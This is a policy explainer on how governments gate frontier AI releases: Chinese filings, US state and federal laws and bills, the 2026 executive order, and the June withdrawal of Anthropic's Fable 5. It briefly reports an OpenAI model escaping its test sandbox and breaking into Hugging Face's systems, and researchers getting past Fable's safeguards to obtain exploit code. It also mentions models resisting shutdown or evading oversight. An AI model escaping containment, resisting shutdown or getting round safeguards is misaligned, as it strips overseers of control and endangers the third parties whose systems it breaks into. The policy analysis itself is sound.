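China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. They set no computing threshold, so they cover even a small model behind a public app, but they do not cover a frontier model that a company uses only internally.

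The company first carries out the assessment under a national standard. It must assemble at least 2,000 test questions and ask the model a sample of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model before they pass the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

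Most of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard are about content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. American laws deal more with whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A model could pass the Chinese tests and still be dangerous in those ways, so the strictest pre-release check now in force isn't mainly a test of frontier capabilities.

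China's internet regulator, the CAC, treats a completed filing as a condition of opening a generative AI service to the public, though on paper a filing looks lighter than approval. By contrast, China's separate rules on recommendation algorithms let a company file up to ten working days after launch and give officials 30 working days to process the filing. Baidu let people with invitation codes use its chatbot, Ernie Bot, from 16 March 2023, but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when officials cleared a first group of services. The generative AI rules were not in force for most of those 168 days, so the gap doesn't measure how long a filing takes.

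The CAC reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes the date each service completed the process but not the date the company applied, so readers can't work out the typical wait from the official lists. The lists show that many companies complete the process, but not how many gave up or changed their product first.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring and assessment of AI risks but adds no approval step for frontier models. The filing rule applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so even for Chinese developers, the requirement depends on where the service is offered.

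### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. For the most computationally intensive systems, it requires a company to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and added criteria about how advanced and risky a system is, so few models are likely to qualify.

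The company doesn't have to wait for the ministry to respond. If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it, and a company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted. The system resembles the EU's on paper, but the maximum fine is negligible for a company that sells AI worldwide.

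The United Kingdom does not legally require developers to take any safety step before releasing a frontier model. The government said in July 2024 that it would place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill to do so. The government's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but developers can refuse.

### California, New York and Illinois

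California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. They must disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

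This is a disclosure requirement. A developer could in principle finish testing in the morning, then publish the report and launch the model together at noon. No official has to read the report first, and the state gets no power to stop the launch. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer would have judged the risk itself, with no application or waiting period. But if the attorney general later disagreed, the launch itself would have been illegal, with a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

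Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban on releasing certain models and instead requires frameworks and reports, as California does. It also cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law therefore lets a developer release a model that the earlier text would have banned, provided the developer publishes an honest report and follows its own framework.

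According to CSIS, lawmakers also removed a requirement for outside evaluation from RAISE after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to Senate Bill 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. California's earlier Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 resembles the other two laws but keeps a requirement for third-party evaluation. The legislature had approved it by June 2026, when Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed it as awaiting the governor's signature. An outside review can take longer than writing a report, especially if few organisations are qualified to do it, as with medical devices in Europe. But the review delays release only if it has to finish first, so a yearly audit of the company's procedures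 would not cause a delay.

### Bills in Congress

President Trump's June 2026 executive order asks developers to share models before release but disclaims any power to license them. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make government review mandatory.

The strictest proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have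 to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment.

A 60-day review would outlast the typical leading model's seven weeks at the frontier, although American rivals would have to wait too.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights.

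The bill sets no pass mark or deadline, and the department would give the developer a report rather than approve or reject the model. The bill also doesn't define when a developer has done enough to count as taking part. A company that had handed over everything requested could argue that it was free to launch while the tests continued. A more cautious company might wait for the report. If Congress wanted to make the tests a real condition of release, it would have to define when a developer has done enough.

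The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte, would mostly extend the state laws to the whole country. Developers would publish a report by the time they deployed a model, and large ones would pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess their safety work at least every six months. Neither the auditors nor the licensed organisation would have to approve a particular model before launch.

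Its most forceful provision would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. A final order could then extend the restriction for another 90 days, so a model could be off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding to renew the order. Courts couldn't review the provisional order on its own, except on constitutional grounds.

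The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary block a model in an emergency, even before it reached users, but developers wouldn't have to clear each model with the secretary first. The act would also override state rules on risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, and would bar the president from restricting models on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident such as a system resisting shutdown or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Developers would have to build the shutdown mechanism in advance, but the bill would not otherwise delay a release.

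Two proposals, both still drafts, differ on who should be able to block a model. A draft by Senate negotiators would give AI companies a legal duty of care and the federal government the power to stop unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has shared its own draft with members of Congress. It would require the Department of Commerce to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. A developer has an obvious interest in making its own models harder to block, although a court hearing would also protect companies from a politically motivated order.

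None of the bills has become law. As of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page *S. 2938* showed no action on the Risk Evaluation Act since its referral to a committee in September 2025. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee after its introduction on 23 July 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917* showed the Kill Switch Act in the Homeland Security Committee. All of them will lapse unless enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

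Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what any AI legislation would look like. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory safety rules on frontier models. But Trump can veto a bill and has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

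### The gates compared

The table leaves out Britain, which has no gate, and Illinois, whose bill differs from the Californian law mainly in requiring outside evaluation.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Safety test | Who decides on release | Time limit | If the regulator is silent | Internal use and trusted access | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Developer's, often with outside evaluators | Developer | Notify within two weeks; report by release | Release goes ahead | Internal: mostly exempt. Trusted: generally covered | Up to 3% of turnover or €15M |
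| China's Interim Measures | Public service that can influence opinion | Company's, then officials' | CAC | None published | Company waits | Neither, if closed to the public | Suspension; fines under other laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations plus other criteria | Company's | Company | None before release | Release goes ahead | Internal: probably exempt. Trusted: probably covered | Up to 30M won |
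| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developer's | Developer | Report by release | Release goes ahead | Internal: risk summaries. Trusted: covered | Up to $1M per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developer's | Developer | Report by release | Release goes ahead | As in California | Up to $1M, then $3M |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Models covered by Commerce rules | NSA's | NSA, through its recommendations | 30 days, plus 30 | Release goes ahead | Applies before first release | No release until changes are made |
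| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department's | Developer, once it takes part | None | Unclear | Internal: information duties. Trusted: covered | At least $1M a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developer's; outside assessors for the largest | Developer, unless Commerce intervenes | Report by release | Release goes ahead | Both covered | Up to $10M a day for defying an order; prison |
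| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Computing worth over $100M, and high revenue | None before release | Developer | None before release | A shutdown order stays in force | Internal: mostly exempt. Trusted: covered | Up to $20M a day for defying an order |

An important difference between AI laws is whether a developer can release a model when the regulator hasn't responded. In China, leaving an application undecided has the same effect as rejecting it. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, as American drug companies could with a new drug before 1962.

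A deadline with automatic release gives the developer a latest possible launch date only if the agency does not respond by then. Like the FDA under its later deadlines, the NSA could respond on the last day with recommendations that take months to carry out. To protect developers from this delay, the bill would need a time limit for checking the changes as well as for the first review.

The government's silence can also help or hurt a developer after the government has acted. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lapses after 45 days if the secretary doesn't issue a final one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer can ask the secretary to reconsider a shutdown, but the request counts as denied if the secretary doesn't reply within five days.

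The penalties vary widely, and some are too small to have much effect on where developers launch. The hypothetical model described earlier earned $40 million a day worldwide, so California's maximum penalty for a single violation equals 36 minutes of revenue. Fear of public embarrassment and stricter laws probably does more than the fine to make large developers comply. Even the $10 million daily penalty for defying an emergency order would leave the model's developer with three quarters of its revenue, which may be why the bill adds court injunctions and prison terms of up to ten years.

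The EU's fine is large enough to affect a launch date, but the fine alone would seldom justify waiting three weeks to do more testing. A company whose only income was that $40 million a day would have an annual turnover of $14.6 billion, so the maximum fine, at 3% of turnover, would be $438 million. Using the market shares mentioned earlier, the model would earn $6 million to $8.8 million a day in the EU, so the delay would cost $126 million to $185 million. It would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the maximum fine by 29 to 42 percentage points, which is a big reduction. The risk of having to withdraw the model could still make a cautious company wait.

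### Trusted access and internal use

California's rules apply even if a developer starts with a small group of customers. Under Senate Bill 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving a few vetted banks access so they can find weaknesses in their own software would therefore probably count as deployment, while giving access to a laboratory hired to test the model would not. The EU's rules apply when a company first supplies a model commercially, whether or not the public can use it.

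The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition as California but would let a developer delay publishing its report if customers have to keep the deployment confidential for security reasons. The developer would have to send the report to the Department of Commerce instead. The Risk Evaluation Act has no exception for outside testers. It defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so read literally, it would stop a company from sending a model to an independent laboratory until the company was taking part in the government's programme. Baidu's months of invitation-only use suggest that China's rules leave more room for trusted access.

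Internal use is harder to regulate than release because no customer receives the model. If the law requires a review only before release, a developer can submit a finished model for review and immediately start using it inside the company. Its engineers can use the model to write code and help train its successor before the public has access. The model may not yet have safeguards against misuse, because developers often add those for outside users. It could also escape its restrictions, or a thief could copy its weights, before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

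A safety review before release sets the developer back less than the lost revenue alone would, because chips that would have served customers during a 30-day review can run experiments instead, and that research may lead to a better model later. A long review could therefore widen the gap between what a developer's own staff can use and what everyone else can, without changing which country gets the model first.

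California's law requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it handles catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk of a model evading human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. It could still use a model heavily for most of a quarter before officials heard about it, and they would have no power to stop that use.

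The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed was also stronger on this point. It defined deployment to include using a model, except to develop or evaluate it, so the ban on unreasonable risk would have covered a developer that used a dangerous model in its own business. The amendments removed that ban.

Most of the EU's rules begin to apply when a developer puts a model on the market. The AI Act's preamble excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. So a company that uses an unreleased model to run a service for European customers could fall under the Act, even if the customers never interact with the model directly. Using the model to help with research would be easier to defend as purely internal.

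Of the American bills, the FRONTIER Act would go furthest in regulating how developers use their models internally. Large developers would report to the Department of Commerce every three months on the risks of internal use, and outside assessors would have to examine the very largest developers' internal use as well as their releases. An emergency order could stop a developer from using its own model or continuing to train it. A developer couldn't avoid such an order by launching in another country, because the order would apply to the training and internal use themselves.

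Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a developer would have to take part in its testing programme and supply materials on request from the start of a training run, and could be fined for refusing even if it never released the model. But the ban on deployment wouldn't stop the developer from using the model internally during the tests.

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that make their systems available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, so a company that kept all its models to itself would be outside it. It also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, which could cause trouble in the kind of case that prompted the bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites an OpenAI model that escaped its testing sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In such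 a case, the government would probably argue that the test ended when the model got out, but the bill's text doesn't settle the point.

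## How has the US government delayed and cleared AI releases?

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models so tightly that the company withdrew them worldwide, and persuaded OpenAI to postpone a public launch. No law required developers to get approval. Anthropic's public model was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI's launched 13 days late. Neither company launched abroad in the meantime. Officials helped decide which organisations could use the models first, and most or all of them seem to have been American.

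### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review for "covered frontier models". A model is covered if its cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, pass a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The tests behind that threshold are classified. State laws such as California's instead base their thresholds on computing power. The order does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

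A participating developer can ask whether an unreleased model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. The aim is to protect critical infrastructure. A hospital or bank that gets a model that is good at hacking before criminals do can use it to find and fix security flaws in its own software.

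The order's 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, though some news reports treated them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. Officials could have a model for 30 days and partners such as hospitals and banks for another 60, so the public would wait 90 days without anyone violating the order.

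An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the government's part alone. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that this is longer than a whole product cycle. Ninety days is also nearly twice the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays at the frontier.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing them. The disclaimer covers only that section. Another section preserves the powers that agencies already have under existing laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days later.

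### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that the project had roughly 200 member organisations in more than 15 countries.

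On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees.

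The order was aimed at foreigners, and Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick relied on export control law, although lawyers dispute whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the rules he cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the Commerce Department had used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

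The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic responded that the findings were minor. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model.

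Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing its position, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military use, but Anthropic complained that it gave no details of the security concern. The administration also claimed that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If so, Lutnick may have sent his letter as much because of the company's conduct as because of the model.

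Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that US officials and other outside groups tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, that approval protected Anthropic for only three days. A developer deciding where to launch would have to consider the chance of a later withdrawal as well as the length of any review.

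Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic described as American, from the controls on Mythos but not Fable. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

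Anthropic brought Fable back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Because of a dispute with one government, Anthropic changed the product for users in every country.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to assign its own technical staff to help with the tests. It made these voluntary commitments publicly on the day the government lifted its controls.

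### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials were concerned because GPT-5.6's abilities were similar to Mythos's.

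On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to selected partners through its API and its coding tool, Codex, but not to ordinary ChatGPT users. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it limited the preview at the government's request and warned that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

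The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed that the administration had given the company a "green light", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI announced the public launch that night, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms that it went ahead on 9 July.

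| Model and users | Access stopped or due | Access began or resumed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, public | Stopped 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5, approved American organisations | Stopped 12 June | From 26 June | At least 14 days |
| GPT-5.6, approved organisations | Due 26 June | 26 June | None |
| GPT-5.6, public | Due 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |

The GPT-5.6 figure is unusually informative because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said what the company would otherwise have done. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch that day.

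The government may still not have caused the whole delay. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human safety testing before the public launch, according to Roytburg and Nolan, and it also said it was phasing the release partly because it was uncertain about the model's capabilities. It might have found a problem and delayed the launch anyway. But Altman's post is better evidence of the original plan, even though he had an interest in blaming the government.

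The delays of 13 and 19 days equal 27% and 39% of a seven-week lead at the frontier, though neither was long by the standards of medicines or medical devices. For the hypothetical developer earning $40 million a day from a new model, a 13-day delay would put up to $520 million at risk.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, within the order's 60-day deadline. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News two days later but gave no details, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August the White House presented the framework to selected companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

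The administration told the companies that it wouldn't publish the framework. The executive order requires secrecy only for the cyber tests. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is classified but the framework is not. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

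A developer outside the meeting therefore can't tell from public documents whether its next model will be covered, how long a review might take or who will get access first. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies won't volunteer for a process they know so little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the White House had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Leaving them out is odd if the aim is security, because open-weight releases can't be undone.

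In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House still hadn't done so by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The secrecy also makes it hard to measure delays. Even if a developer announces its launch date, outsiders don't know when the review began, whether officials asked for changes or whether the developer could have launched sooner. China's public lists of filings have the same problem.

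### Access for British testers

American officials also told developers not to share unreleased models with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, then reversed the instruction in October. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's June launch, according to Anthropic. Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

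The instruction didn't by itself change where anyone launched a model, but it could have left British officials knowing less about a model when it reached the British public. British testing depends on developers cooperating and, as this episode showed, on the US government allowing it.

American officials would have a stronger case for controlling access if a foreign tester might leak a model or its vulnerabilities. But a second experienced group of testers could find problems the first missed. Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards after both governments had tested them, which suggests that extra testers can be useful even for a model already tested for thousands of hours.

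### Later models and companies' own delays

It is much harder to tell whether government review affected GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon. The public record doesn't establish that officials delayed any of them. AFP reported that OpenAI began by giving Astra to selected customers in September, and Business Today reported that Google restricted initial access to Argon. But companies also limit access by choice, as Anthropic did when it kept its first Mythos model from wide release in the spring, before the executive order existed.

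Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model spent 30 days with the NSA or 30 days in its developer's own tests. A limited launch therefore shouldn't count as a government delay without further evidence, such as a letter or a statement from the developer. The June cases had both kinds of evidence.

OpenAI appears to have decided on its own to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the decision followed internal safety tests. Counting it as a government hold would exaggerate the effect of official review, although a company may be more willing to delay a risky model when it expects trouble from the government.

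The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, including its December milestones, concerns the companies' internal controls and audits. It doesn't add another review by officials before release, though better controls might cause a company to delay a model.

### Is this a licensing system?

Responding to the report that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official described the testing as voluntary and noted that the order denies creating a licensing requirement.

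Some facts support this position. The order has no penalty for refusing a review, and only Anthropic is known to have received a letter like the one of 12 June. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 before Anthropic shut off its models, so fear of similar treatment can't be the only reason OpenAI cooperated.

Critics on the right and left nevertheless say the arrangement amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order created an involuntary preapproval system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, similarly describes an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

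On the left, the Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. It is particularly worried about favouritism, since under secret rules officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's. Conner wrote both this critique and the later article on the framework, so the two aren't independent assessments.

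Some critics accept the government having the power to stop a release, and object mainly to the lack of published standards and a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

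Four House members, two from each party, pressed the same point in a letter to Lutnick, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other available models had the same capability, whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could resume. The first question is especially important given Anthropic's account of its tests. If weaker models could do the same things, restricting only Fable and Mythos did little to keep those abilities from foreign military users.

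The administration also has a legal reason to avoid the word "licensing". An article in Just Security argues that the government couldn't lawfully require permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. An informal request is much harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to it has no order to contest in court. A customer with employees in Canada did sue over the letter to Anthropic, but the court may have little left to decide now that the controls have been withdrawn.

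The June letter was a release gate while it lasted, since Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it ignored it. The request to OpenAI had no stated penalty, but it was also a gate in practice because OpenAI could hardly have felt free to refuse. It came less than two weeks after the shutdown of Fable, and Lutnick, who had signed Anthropic's letter, was discussing GPT-5.6 with Altman. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

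It is less clear that the August framework is one. The companies at the White House agreed to it, but large developers might accept some testing even without a threat, because it gives them early warning of problems and a better relationship with the government. The critics' case would be much stronger if officials punished a developer for refusing a review.

### Who got access first?

In these cases, the government changed when ordinary users got access to the models, but not the order in which countries got it. No developer launched abroad first. Fable had launched publicly before the shutdown, and Americans and foreigners regained access on the same day. The public launch of GPT-5.6 was delayed for everyone.

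The Foundation for American Innovation, however, described the first organisations to use GPT-5.6 as apparently a small set of American companies. OpenAI's announcement didn't give their nationalities, but it complained that the process kept the model from "global partners". Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that OpenAI started expanding the preview globally when it announced the public launch, 11 days after the first partners got access.

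If OpenAI had otherwise planned to open the model in all its markets on 26 June, this was a form of displacement, because the US got the model before the other markets instead of at the same time. The advantage went to the country that imposed the check, the reverse of what happened with medicines before 1992.

The direction differed because American drug rules restricted what companies could sell to Americans, while the Commerce letter restricted what foreigners could use and so prohibited launching abroad first. The request to OpenAI didn't legally prevent a launch abroad, but Commerce had just shown that it could order an American company to cut off foreign users immediately. Launching abroad would also have been the response most likely to provoke the officials, because their main fear was that foreign adversaries would get the model.

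Allies bore some of the harm. Project Glasswing's foreign members lost access to Mythos on 12 June, including any that were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Approved American organisations could use it again from 26 June, but foreign ones needed a licence until the controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic was still working with the government at that point to expand access for its international partners.

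## Do AI models arrive later in stricter countries?

American developers have released most of their models in Europe at the same time as in the United States. GovAI studied 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026 and found that 11% reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. The main cause seems to have been data protection law, which governs how companies use information about people. The UK has a similar law but enforces it less aggressively. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed a release, but the European Commission couldn't yet enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

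### How GovAI counted delays

GovAI counted a release as late if Europeans got it after Americans did, and its percentages also include releases that never reached Europe. Its summary doesn't give a minimum delay, and a minor update counts as much as the best model in the world. A rate of 11% therefore doesn't mean that Europeans went without the best models 11% of the time.

The percentages work out to about 41 late or missing releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The total of about 67 nearly matches the 68 cases whose causes GovAI assessed, so GovAI probably counted a model that was late in both places as two cases.

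GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, which leaves three in neither group. Regulation would explain less than half of the cases only if at least 23 of the 56 attributions were wrong. That would be a lot of mistakes, but they might not be independent. GovAI relied on public sources, so a developer that wrongly blamed regulation for several launches could have misled the researchers about all of them. GovAI also accepts that regulation may not have been the only cause in any given case, and its report hasn't been formally peer reviewed.

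### Which releases were late

Meta had the highest rate of late or missing releases, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, which raises the average considerably. If Meta had made a quarter of the 375 releases, for example, it would account for about 24 of the 41 late or missing releases in the EU, and the combined EU rate for the other three developers would be about 6%.

The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch's Capabilities Index at the time. The EU had to wait 71 days for app access to one such model, Claude 3 Opus, and that was longer than a model typically keeps the highest rank.

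Opus was available on time in the EU through the API, but it was late in the app because the app itself hadn't launched there. Anthropic opened the app in the US and the UK in July 2023 but didn't offer it in the EU until May 2024, so it's unlikely that European officials had concerns about Opus in particular.

Delays became less common over time. GovAI suggests that the developers grew from research organisations into commercial ones, with better legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere. Regulators also clarified how data protection law applies to language models. Both explanations are plausible. If delays fell because companies matured, a new law might cause few delays even while its meaning was unclear. If they fell because guidance became clearer, each new law could cause another round of delays until regulators explained it.

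GovAI found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that was late or missing in either place. Developers limited several models, including GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, to selected organisations, but most Americans couldn't use those either.

Meta's launch of its Muse Spark model in April 2026 is hard to reconcile with that count of zero. Shrivastava (2026) reported in *'Muse Spark' will power Meta AI assistant on app and web* that the updated assistant would start in the US and reach more countries later. GovAI may have treated a staggered launch as a single release, in which case its figures could miss some short delays.

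### Why data protection law causes delays

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any use of information about identifiable people in the EU, including to train a model. A company needs a legal basis for that use, such as a person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs that person's rights. It must also assess the risks before any high-risk use. National regulators can order it to stop using the data, and the maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 3% under the AI Act for general-purpose models.

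This law doesn't require a developer to get a regulator's approval for each model it releases. But if the developer isn't sure that its training was legal, launching in the EU increases the risk of an investigation, and waiting avoids some of that risk.

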